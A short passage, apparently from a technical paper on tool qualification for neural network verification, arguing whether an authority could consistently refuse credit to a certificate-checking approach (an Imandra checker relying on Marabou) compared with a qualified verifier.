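Only the first row counts against checking in particular. A qualified verifier reads the network file within the qualified process, but the existing Imandra checker relies on Marabou, which is unqualified, to read it. An authority could reasonably refuse credit for this arrangement even if the theorem about the checker were complete. Rounding and coverage are reasons to ask for more evidence about the network under either approach, so an authority that accepted a qualified verifier's result without that evidence could not consistently demand it from an applicant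 who uses certificates.
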